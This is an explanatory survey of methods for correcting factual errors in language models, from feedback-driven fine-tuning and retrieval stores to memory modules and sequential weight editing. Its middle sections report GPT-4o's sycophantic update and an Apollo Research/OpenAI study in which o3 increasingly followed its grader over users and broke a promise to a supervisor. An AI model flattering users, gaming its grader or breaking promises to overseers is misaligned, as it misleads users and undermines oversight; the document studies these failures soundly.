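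Next, a classifier estimates the probability that the passages do not support the answer. About 70% of its training data came from automatically altering good answers, such as by replacing Einstein with Newton, changing a number or inserting "not". If the probability exceeds 0.7, the system trains a LoRA adapter, which is an addition to the model's weights.

For this training, the system needs an example of what the model should have said. It gets one by running the original model on the same question and passages with the adapter switched off. Call the resulting probabilities P_ret, and those of the model in training P_gen. Training then minimises

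L_CE + 0.4 · KL(P_gen ‖ P_ret) + 0.6 · [KL(P⁺ ‖ P_ret) − KL(P⁻ ‖ P_ret)].

L_CE is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the second term keeps the model close to the reference. P⁺ comes from answers the classifier rated as safe, and P⁻ from answers it rated as hallucinations. The last term pulls the safe answers towards the reference and pushes the others away from it.

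Dwivedi and Mishra report that the hallucination rate fell from 35.4% to 18.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods. They used only 100 to 200 questions per test set, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The bigger problem is that they measure the hallucination rate as the share of answers the classifier flags. The same kind of classifier triggers the training and picks the good and bad examples, so the model may have learned to avoid being flagged without becoming more accurate. They also used TruthfulQA for some of the classifier's training data and to tune the settings.

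The reference answers are also doubtful because they come from the original model with retrieved passages, nearly the same set-up as the baseline that the classifier flagged 35.4% of the time. When the model misreads a passage, the reference answer can contain the same mistake.

It is also unclear how much the training loop contributes. Without the question-rewriting step, the flagged share was 31.2%, not far below the baseline, while ordinary LoRA training without any detector reduced it to 26.1%. The preference test doesn't settle the matter either. Dwivedi and Mishra call it a human evaluation, but the judge was GPT-4, which chose the full system over the base model in 54.5% of comparisons on 200 examples. That result could easily be due to chance. The bibliography is also careless, listing a paper called *Self-RAG* twice with different authors and the same identifying number.

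*AutoRAG-LoRA* clearly shows how to build a feedback loop but offers weak evidence that the loop works. Its case for improvement "over time" depends on early corrections surviving later ones, and it reports no test of whether they do.

### When user approval becomes the reward

Ratings can mislead even when each one is sincere. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

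OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users can favour agreeable answers.

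Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the version because users had liked it. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28 and later called the release the wrong decision.

The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI suspects that changes that looked helpful individually were harmful together. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account measures whether the update made the model less accurate on factual questions.

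Still, the same reward could affect factual answers. The neighbour who insists that the Lindholm closes on Mondays may give a thumbs-up to a model that agrees and a thumbs-down to one that says Tuesday. More ratings from people who share the mistake would not help, since they would reward the same wrong answer. Developers can avoid this by using ratings to choose which answers to check, then checking them against a source.

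OpenAI kept using feedback after the episode. GPT-5, released later that year, has a router that chooses which of several models answers a question. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as when users switch models and which answers they prefer, as well as on measured correctness. This is continual learning from users in a widely used product, but the learning is limited because the router only chooses between models.

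### When a model learns what its grader rewards

A model can learn to please automatic graders as well as people. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether this tendency grows during reinforcement learning. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a single training run without safety training.

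The difficulty is that a model serving its users and a model serving its grader behave alike as long as both want the same thing. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented memos, articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style, f, while users prefer the opposite. The other learned the reverse. They then measured

rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when users prefer f.

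A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. The test was repeated with the developer's leadership and a fictional EU law in place of users.

The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late versions, while gaps between the other parties changed little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, shows a clear rise on two of the four main coding tests and mixed results on the other two. The researchers found that none of the other explanations they checked accounted for the change, including the possibility that later versions had absorbed the invented documents better.

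They also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
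|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The experiment didn't involve factual questions, and the versions all came from one run of one model. But the same thing could happen in a loop that corrects hallucinations, where the detector acts as the grader. If the detector accepts any claim with a citation, for example, training could teach the model to add citations whether or not they support the claim. The detector's error rates, measured on ordinary answers, would then no longer apply.

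This risk can arise without continual correction, since o3's tendency grew within a single training run. It seems to depend on how long training continues against the same grader, and a continual loop has no planned end. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for the tendency during training as well as after release. They doubt that more varied training examples alone would remove it, because a model that predicts its grader well can score as highly as one that does what its developers intended. Having people check a sample of answers against sources not used in training would also help.

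### False facts from users and from the model itself

Published work shows that hostile users can plant false facts in a model through their feedback. A developer can limit how much any one user's feedback counts, but this also slows down genuine corrections, such as the first visitor's report of the Lindholm's new hours. The limit also fails if one person controls many accounts. A better rule is that a single report can prompt a check but can't change the model until the developer has confirmed the report with the museum or another reliable source.

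The model's own answers can mislead in a similar way. Suppose it answers Monday 60% of the time and Tuesday 40%, and the developer has no source. The developer asks the question five times, takes the most common answer as correct, and repeats this to build a training set. Monday wins 68% of these votes. If training makes the model's answers match the training set, Monday will win 81% of the votes in the next round and 95% in the one after. The model now answers Monday almost every time, although nobody has checked the museum's notice. Comparing repeated answers would have revealed the uncertainty at the start, but by the third round the answers rarely disagree.

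Without the vote, training on the model's own answers would not favour Monday on average. But each training set is a finite sample, so each answer's share shifts a little at random every round, and over enough rounds one answer can disappear. In this simplified case, the model would lose the correct answer 60% of the time.

A developer can still train a model on its own answers if something other than the model determines which are true. Wen and colleagues' method checks each claim against outside sources before rewarding the model for it. If no source settles whether a claim is true, the developer can leave that claim out of the training data.

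## Corrections that leave the model's weights unchanged

Once a developer has confirmed that the Lindholm museum now closes on Tuesdays, they can correct the model in minutes without training it. The correction can go into the text the model reads, a small module attached to the model, or the numbers the model computes while it answers. The original weights don't change, so the correction can't erase anything they hold, and the developer can usually undo the correction by deleting it. But the old closing day also stays in the weights, and the model can still give it when the correction fails to take effect.

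### Putting the right fact in the prompt

The simplest method is in-context editing. The developer adds a line to the model's instructions, such as: "The Lindholm museum is closed on Tuesdays and open every other day." When a visitor asks about a Monday visit, the model reads this line along with the question. The question doesn't have to match the line's wording, because the model can infer that the museum is open on Mondays.

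Models don't always use what they read, though. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors and found that the larger model fixed 95.6% of them when a user complained and 86.3% without a complaint. The smaller model fixed 77.9% and 42.7% respectively, so it missed more than a fifth of the errors that a user had pointed out.

The wording of the note may matter too. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models working as agents that called outside tools. When a failed call and its error message stayed in the context, every model became more likely to write the same call again. The models repeated it token for token in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the failed call, and the error message did little to counteract it. The study tested tool calls, not facts, but a cautious developer might still write "Closed on Tuesdays"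 rather than "Closed on Tuesdays, not Mondays", to keep the wrong day out of the context.

### Feedback Friction

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how fully models use near-ideal feedback that doesn't give away the answer. A solver model answered a question. If it was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and sometimes a full worked solution, explained the mistake. The solver then tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context, for up to ten rounds. A filter masked the final answer wherever the feedback revealed it.

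The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice exams, graduate-level science, and long multiplication. For each task, the researchers estimated a target accuracy that a model would reach if it used all the feedback it received.

Every solver levelled off below its target, usually after two to four rounds of quick improvement. Even the best models ended 15 to 25% short on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8% short on GPQA, the science test. Detailed feedback helped. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when the feedback said only that its answer was wrong. AIME has only 30 questions, so the difference is eight questions.

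Bad feedback explains only some of the remaining errors. The researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify the questions that the two Claude versions never solved on four of the tasks. Depending on the task and version, the solver had not followed clear, accurate feedback in 63 to 100% of these cases. The figure was about 72% on TriviaQA, the task closest to the museum question. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

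Nobody knows why this happens. Jiang and colleagues found no significant link between a model's initial confidence in its answers and its later improvement. The subject's familiarity, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and the number of reasoning steps the question needed didn't matter either. Different models kept getting different questions wrong. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the target.

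Some of this resistance may be justified, because a model that gave way to every objection would also accept false corrections. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Scout kept answering that the Green Revolution began with wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties, while the feedback pushed it towards another crop. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Borlaug's wheat, so the answer key may be wrong.

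More importantly for factual corrections, the feedback left out the answer. A solver that doesn't know a fact may be unable to work it out from even an accurate hint. The developer of a museum guide can state the closing day, which makes the model's task easier. The model may still fail, since Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models struggled to accept information that contradicted what they had learned.

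Models do much better when feedback states exactly what is missing. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. After each answer, the model received the items it had failed. By the fifth answer, most commercial models and most open models with at least 70 billion weights scored above 90%. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, a gain of 79.7 points. When it had to find its own faults, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points. Using the same checklist for feedback and scoring makes high scores easier to reach, but factual corrections also specify what the answer must contain.

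### Do newer models use feedback better?

Models still sometimes ignore feedback. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, up to five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, then judged 842 of the revisions and rated 44% as addressing all the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. In one case, GPT-5.2 was told to act as a business adviser and decline unrelated questions, but it answered one about art. After each reminder, it only changed the business it recommended.

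Even a revision that addressed all the feedback sometimes failed because it broke a requirement that the previous answer had met. This is a small version of the locality problem, though the weights don't change.

The content of the feedback mattered a great deal on a test of specialist knowledge. When the critic knew the marking scheme, models went on to meet 73.8% of the requirements they had first missed. When the critic didn't know it, they met 36.8%, about the same as the 36.5% they met by starting again without feedback. Vague feedback can therefore appear to work when the model has only had more attempts.

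Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, made the same comparison with 13 open models. On olympiad mathematics, models allowed ten attempts averaged 43.9% without feedback, 48.6% with feedback they wrote themselves, and 60.5% with feedback from the best available teacher model. Across the four kinds of task, which model received the feedback explained 77 to 97% of the variation in improvement, while which model gave it explained only 1 to 12%. A well-written correction may work in one model and fail in another, so a developer who changes the underlying model should retest the stored corrections.

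### A searchable store of corrections

A prompt has room for a few corrections, but a busy service may collect thousands. According to *GenericAgent* (2026), models have more trouble retrieving facts from the middle of a long context, and irrelevant text competes for their attention. A developer can avoid much of both problems by keeping the corrections in a separate store and showing the model only those that seem relevant.

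For the Lindholm, the developer saves a note with the new closing day, its source and the date the change took effect. A program converts the note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the program converts it too, then copies the few notes with the most similar embeddings into the context. The model then answers as it would with in-context editing.

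Both the search and the model have to succeed. If the search finds the note for 90% of relevant questions and the model follows it in 95% of those cases, the correction works for 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of relevant questions. The search might miss the note when a visitor asks what is open in the old town on Monday, because the question doesn't name the museum. It might also find the note for a question about the museum's café, which keeps different hours, and the model could then apply the museum's closing day to the café.

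Notes can also contradict each other. Suppose the museum moves its closing day again, to Wednesday, and the developer adds a note without removing the old one. The two notes are almost identical, so the search will probably return both. The system needs a rule for replacing notes, which can use their dates and sources. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes memory tools that let an agent create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations. An agent with these tools can replace the old note itself, but it can also delete a correct one.

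Agents can also write down general lessons from their work. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides this job into three roles. A generator attempts a task, a reflector examines what went right or wrong, and a curator turns the lessons into short entries. The same model played all three roles in the main tests. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it proved helpful or harmful. An ordinary program, not a language model, merges new entries into the list, so existing ones keep their wording. The researchers report average gains of 10.6% over strong alternatives on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

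They chose this design because rewriting the notes as a whole can erase most of their content. In one run of an earlier system, a model rewrote all its notes at every step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. After the next rewrite, the notes were 122 tokens long and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored without notes.

That was a single extreme case, but smaller losses occur elsewhere. When Yen and colleagues replaced the record of earlier attempts with a summary, success rates fell by 14.4 points on a medical test, 7.2 on research tasks and 6.1 on specialist knowledge, but hardly changed on coding or instruction-following. A summary of the museum notes could say that the hours have changed but omit the day.

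Separate entries preserve detail, but the detail may be false. Zhang and colleagues' method removes duplicates by comparing embeddings, so it could treat "closes on Tuesdays" and "closes on Wednesdays" as duplicates. The helpful and harmful counts also depend on the agent learning whether it succeeded. It learns that it failed when a program crashes, but often not when it gives a false answer that users don't report.

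### Memory modules inside the model

Other methods store the correction as numbers inside the model instead of text. GRACE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues published in 2023, attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a key k, a radius ε and a replacement value v. The key is the layer's activation for the question that exposed the error. The developer trains the value so that, when it replaces the layer's normal output, the model gives the right answer. For a new question with activation h, the layer outputs

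v, if the distance between h and k is at most ε; otherwise its normal output.

The question "When is the Lindholm closed?" falls within the radius, so the model outputs the corrected answer, Tuesday, but a rephrasing such as "Which day is the Lindholm shut?" may fall outside it, and the model then outputs Monday. When a later correction lands close to an existing key, GRACE widens that entry's radius if the answers match and shrinks it to keep the two apart if they differ.

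A wider radius catches more rewordings but also more unrelated questions, and the risk of applying a correction to an unrelated question grows with the number of entries. Suppose an unrelated question has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling within any one entry's radius, independently of the others. With 10,000 entries, the chance that at least one wrongly applies is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%.

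WISE, published in 2024, trains a copy of one of the model's feed-forward weight matrices and keeps the original. For each question, it measures how much the copy would change the layer's output. A large change suggests that the question concerns a correction, so the model uses the copy; otherwise it uses the original. WISE handles reworded questions much better than GRACE, but many corrections share the copy and can overwrite one another.

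Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, try to keep corrections separate by storing them in a new table of weights that starts at zero. The museum question produces 14,336 activations at the chosen layer, and MEMOIR selects the 4,096 largest. A fixed shuffle maps these to 4,096 columns of the new table, and training changes only those columns. MEMOIR also saves the list of columns. When a new question's list overlaps enough with a saved one, the model uses the columns on the saved list. If no saved list overlaps enough, the model doesn't use the new table.

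*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the WISE design with several side memories and regular checks. When too many corrections in a memory fail, the system deletes the worst memory and trains a new one on the failed examples. It also trains similar corrections together to reduce conflicts.

Both papers tested Llama 3 8B on ZsRE, a set of short factual questions, applying the edits one after another. A score of 1 is perfect.

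| Method | Source of scores | Edits | Edited question | Reworded question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | *MEMOIR* | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | *MEMOIR* | 15,000 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| WISE | *MEMOIR* | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| WISE | *MEMOIR* | 15,000 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | *MEMOIR* | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | *MEMOIR* | 15,000 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
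| GRACE | *REPAIR* | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | *REPAIR* | 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| REPAIR | *REPAIR* | 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

MEMOIR held up best over long sequences of corrections, but its scores can't be compared directly with REPAIR's. The two papers report very different scores for the older methods. For WISE on unrelated questions, one reports 1.00 and the other 0.51. Differences in set-up must account for much of the gap.

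The table also shows that these modules can lose earlier edits, even though the original weights stay unchanged. Each MEMOIR edit uses 29% of the columns, so if the columns were chosen at random, 1,000 edits would change each one about 286 times. MEMOIR limits the resulting damage, but some loss is likely. The first 100 edits still score about 0.90 after all 1,000.

The scores for unrelated questions probably overstate how well these methods leave other answers unchanged. In an example from *REPAIR*, the developer had stored "2006" as the year an athletics competition began. The edited model then answered "2006" when asked when season 5 of a programme called "Ruby" would come out. The paper presents this as a failure of earlier methods such as WISE and GRACE. It is a bad error because the two questions have almost nothing in common. A question about who founded the Lindholm is much closer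 to one about its closing day, so a method could pass the athletics test and still get the founder wrong.

REPAIR also has side effects. After 100 edits, the model's accuracy on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 65.9% to 63.3%. The drop is small, but there should have been almost none if the side memories had stayed off for unrelated questions.

### Temporary changes to activations

A developer can also change a model's activations for one answer and then discard the change. Older versions of this approach make the same adjustment for every question. *LLM-CAS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a controller to choose an adjustment for each question.

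The model first answers normally, and an evaluator scores the answer for hallucination, relevance and fluency. A controller uses these scores and the question to choose a group of neurons, the type of change (such as adding noise, scaling or zeroing) and its size. A further step narrows the change to the neurons that matter most for this question. The model then answers again. During training, reinforcement learning rewards the controller when the second answer scores better.

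LLM-CAS raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 65.1% to 76.0% on StoryCloze, from 41.6% to 44.3% on TriviaQA, and from 33.4% to 35.5% on one version of TruthfulQA. The largest gain has little to do with facts, because the task in StoryCloze is to choose the more sensible of two endings to a story. A fixed adjustment did almost as well, averaging 73.4% across the four multiple-choice tests, compared with 73.7% for LLM-CAS.

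The results for a second model cast doubt on what the StoryCloze gains measure. Mistral 7B rose from 21.5% to 34.4%, but random guessing between the two possible endings would score about 50%. A score that far below chance suggests a problem with how the model's answers were read, and LLM-CAS may have partly corrected that problem instead of improving the model's judgement.

This method supplies no new facts. It might help a model that has learned the Lindholm's hours but fails to recall them, but it can't provide the new hours if they have changed. For open-ended answers, the evaluator during training was another Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, which probably wouldn't have the new hours either.

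### What each question costs

A developer does the work of training once, but these methods add work to every question they cover. If each note takes 30 tokens, putting 10,000 of them in the prompt adds 300,000 tokens per question. Retrieving only the best three reduces that to 90, plus the search. Developers can also save and reuse the computation for instructions that stay the same, which reduces the work of processing long prompts but doesn't help the model find the right note.

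Memory modules need little extra computation. For Llama 3 8B, MEMOIR's added table has about 59 million weights, less than 1% of the model. The fingerprints for 15,000 edits take up about 27 megabytes if each column needs one bit. LLM-CAS needs more computation, since the model has to answer at least twice and an evaluator has to score the first answer.

Corrections are also easier to withdraw in some methods than in others. Deleting a text note or a GRACE entry removes the correction completely. In MEMOIR, deleting the museum's fingerprint stops the model from matching questions to that correction, but training on it also changed columns that other corrections use. To remove it completely, the developer would have to rebuild the module from the remaining corrections.

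## Editing facts in the weights one after another

Fact editing overwrites the Lindholm museum's old closing day in the model's weights, so the model can answer "Tuesday" without a search, extra text or a second memory. Most current methods use an approach called locate-then-edit, which finds the weights that seem to hold a fact and calculates new values for them with a formula instead of training the model on examples. Some of these methods can make thousands of corrections at once, but the model usually breaks down when they make the same corrections one after another.

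### A layer as a memory

A feed-forward layer contains two tables of weights. The first turns the layer's input into a list of numbers called the key, k. The second, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the model's internal representation of the text. In Llama 3 8B, a key has 14,336 numbers and a value has 4,096. Locate-then-edit methods assume that the key identifies a subject, such as the Lindholm museum, and that the value encodes the model's stored information about it.

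Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for the layers that matter for recalling facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's name, and then restored one part of the computation at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single internal state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention outputs.

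This is good evidence that information about the subject passes through these middle layers, but they may not be the best place to change it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that got better results by editing deeper layers.

Meng and colleagues' own editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes one fact in one layer. To correct the Lindholm's closing day, it first computes the museum's key, averaging the layer's activations at the end of the name over 50 random opening phrases. It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Tuesday" when v replaces the layer's output. A KL penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "The Lindholm museum is a". Finally, ROME sets the weights to

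W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Multiplying these new weights by k gives exactly v. C, which is estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys of other facts. Its inverse makes the change smaller in directions that those keys use heavily.

A language model reads from left to right, so it computes the same key for "The Lindholm museum" whether the sentence continues with the closing day or the founder. The new value therefore has to change the model's answer about the day while preserving its answer about the founder, and only the penalty on one short phrase directly protects the latter. Liu and colleagues list making several edits to the same subject as an unsolved problem for these methods.

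### From one fact to thousands

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, computes many edits together. It looks for a change Δ that minimises the total squared error on two sets of facts:

Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − v‖² over the preserved facts + Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − v‖² over the new facts.

The solution is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

K₁ contains the new keys side by side. R contains the residuals, the differences between the values the developer wants and those the layer currently gives. C₀ summarises the preserved keys. Nobody can list every fact a model stores, so MEMIT estimates C₀ from sample text and multiplies the estimate by a factor, typically 15,000, that sets how much weight the preserved facts get relative to the new ones. MEMIT also spreads each correction over several layers.

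On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, MEMIT made 10,000 edits at once on ZsRE, a set of short factual questions. The model then answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the reworded ones correctly, while its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. ROME made the same edits one at a time and scored 21.0%, 19.6% and 0.9% on the same three measures. Ordinary fine-tuning also beat ROME on the edited questions, with 69.6% correct, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its making all the changes at once.

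MEMIT needs a consistent list of facts, so the developer has to remove conflicting requests before running it. It also treats the two directions of a fact separately, so a model edited to give the name of Apple's chief executive may still fail when asked which company that person runs.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects old facts more strictly. It multiplies each change Δ by a projection P that removes any part that would affect the preserved keys K₀, so that ΔPK₀ = 0. For example, if every preserved key had the form (a, 0), an edit could change only the second weight. For sequences of edits, it also penalises changes to the answers at previously edited keys.

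The guarantee covers only what the sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts represents. It is also approximate, because AlphaEdit treats directions that the preserved keys barely use as unused.

Fang and colleagues tested their editing method on Llama 3 8B with CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true facts with false ones, such as giving France a different capital. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The edits also affected similar subjects, for which the true answer was more probable than the false one on 89.5% of questions before editing and 67.9% afterwards. CounterFact measures whether a method can overwrite facts, so these results don't show whether it can fix verified hallucinations.

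Liu and colleagues show that the three methods solve versions of the same least-squares problem. The solution becomes ROME's formula when the new facts get overwhelming weight, and a formula like AlphaEdit's when the preserved facts do.

### Two corrections that interfere

One correction can damage another even in a memory with two-number keys and a single output. An output of 1 means "closed on Tuesdays" and 0 means "open on Tuesdays". The weights start at W = (0, 0), so the output is 0 for every museum.

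The Lindholm's key is (1, 0), and its output should now be 1. The smallest change that achieves this gives W = (1, 0). A nearby gallery has the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the Lindholm's, so its output rises from 0 to 0.6. The developer notices and corrects it back to 0. The smallest change that does so is −0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.36, −0.48), which gives

W = (0.64, −0.48).

The gallery's output is now 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, as intended, but the Lindholm's has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

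The memory can store both facts if we solve for them together. The Lindholm requires w₁ = 1, and the gallery then requires 0.6 + 0.8w₂ = 0, so W = (1, −0.75). The damage came from choosing the second change without regard to the first.

### What happens after thousands of edits

In several experiments, models broke down as edits accumulated. In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), six editing methods each made 5,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. Most broke the model well before 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit lasted longest. Liu and colleagues (2026) used a harsher test, changing the weights one fact at a time. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 CounterFact edits, and the model got much worse at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits.

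Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000, again in batches of 100. The table shows how often, on CounterFact, the new answer was more probable than the old one.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
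| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A model that assigned probabilities at random would score about 50%, because the test compares only two answers. Scores on stricter tests, which require the new answer to be the model's top choice, can fall to zero when a model breaks down.

GPT-J's recovery is puzzling, because more edits should not repair a broken model. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a measurement error. GPT-J's scores on general tests declined only gradually, so the figure at 5,000 edits may be the wrong one.

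The damage to Llama 3 8B went well beyond the edited facts, so a developer who tested only those facts would not see all of it. By 10,000 edits, the model's score on the MMLU exam had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on a yes-or-no reading test from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, it also became much worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

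Problems can also appear earlier. In the reproduction, edited models wrote incoherent text even when they scored high on the facts. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. It reached 99.8% success on Qwen2.5 3B after 2,000 edits, but only 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer, which probably makes the formula's prediction of a weight change's effect wrong. Phi-3 combines weight matrices that other models keep separate, which may prevent AlphaEdit from finding the right place to edit.

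### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues trace the breakdown to growth in the edited weights. They measure the size of a weight table, ‖W‖, as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and derive an upper limit on it after t edits:

- If each edit ignores earlier ones, as repeated MEMIT does, ‖W₀‖ + C_r t / (2√λ_min).
- If earlier edits enter only as a penalty, the class in which they put AlphaEdit, ‖W₀‖ + (C_r C_k / α)(1 + log t).
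- If each update matches the joint solution, ‖W₀‖ + C_r C_k / α.

W₀ is the original table, and C_k and C_r are the largest sizes a key and a residual can have, respectively. λ_min and α are larger when the keys cover every direction well. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits in the first case, grows logarithmically in the second and stays constant in the third.

Liu and colleagues check these limits on a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0, every key is 1, each edit has a target output of 1, and the preserved facts count as much as one edit. The weight should end up close to 1.

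| Edits | Earlier edits ignored | Earlier edits as a penalty | Joint solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.02 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.20 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.79 | 1.00 |

The first two methods overshoot because they keep adding the original gap of 1 after earlier edits have closed it. The penalty makes each new step smaller but doesn't stop the overshoot.

The measured weights grew in the same order, but the limits describe the slow drift before a collapse better than the collapse itself. When MEMIT used earlier edits as a penalty, the weights grew far faster than logarithmically around 6,000 edits, just as the success rate and general ability fell. Liu and colleagues say that keys and residuals can grow with the weights, so C_k and C_r stop being constant.

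Shrinking or filtering each change after computing it helps only partly. Liu and colleagues tried four such methods on a version of AlphaEdit that ignored earlier edits, and the methods delayed failure by only a few hundred edits. Limiting the change within the objective itself may work better. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) adds a penalty on weight growth, combines it with early stopping, and reports 10,000 sequential edits without loss of performance on other tasks.

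### An update that matches the joint solution

Liu and colleagues' batch-equivalent update takes one correction at a time but arrives at the same weights as solving for all of them together. Let Δ be the total change to the original weights so far. For a new key k, the update adds

(r − Δk) kᵀA⁻¹.

The residual r is the difference between the value the developer wants and the one the original model produces. Subtracting Δk accounts for the change earlier edits have already made to this subject's value. A is the running total of C₀ and kkᵀ for every edited key, including the new one, and its inverse reduces the update's effect on keys already in use.

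In the museum example, the original model already gave the gallery the right output, so r = 0. The Lindholm edit then raised it by Δk = 0.6, which leaves −0.6 to correct. If the preserved facts count for almost nothing, A has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and kᵀA⁻¹ comes to (0, 1.25). The update is

−0.6 × (0, 1.25) = (0, −0.75).

Adding this update to the weights (1, 0) gives the joint solution, (1, −0.75). The first weight doesn't change, so the Lindholm's output stays at 1. Without the subtraction, the update would be zero and the gallery's output would stay at 0.6.

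AlphaEdit's published formula is closer to the batch-equivalent version than Liu and colleagues' classification suggests. Fang and colleagues measure the residual on the current weights, which amounts to the same subtraction, so the two formulas are algebraically the same when the keys and target values are fixed. The difference in practice may therefore come from the inputs. An editor that works on the latest model takes its keys and values from weights that earlier edits have already shifted, while the batch-equivalent method takes them from the original model, so drift can't make them larger.

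For each edited layer, the developer therefore has to keep the original weights (about 0.2 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B) and A or its inverse (about 0.8 gigabytes). Other editing methods already store a table as large as A, so only the original weights take extra memory, about 1 gigabyte for five layers regardless of the number of edits.

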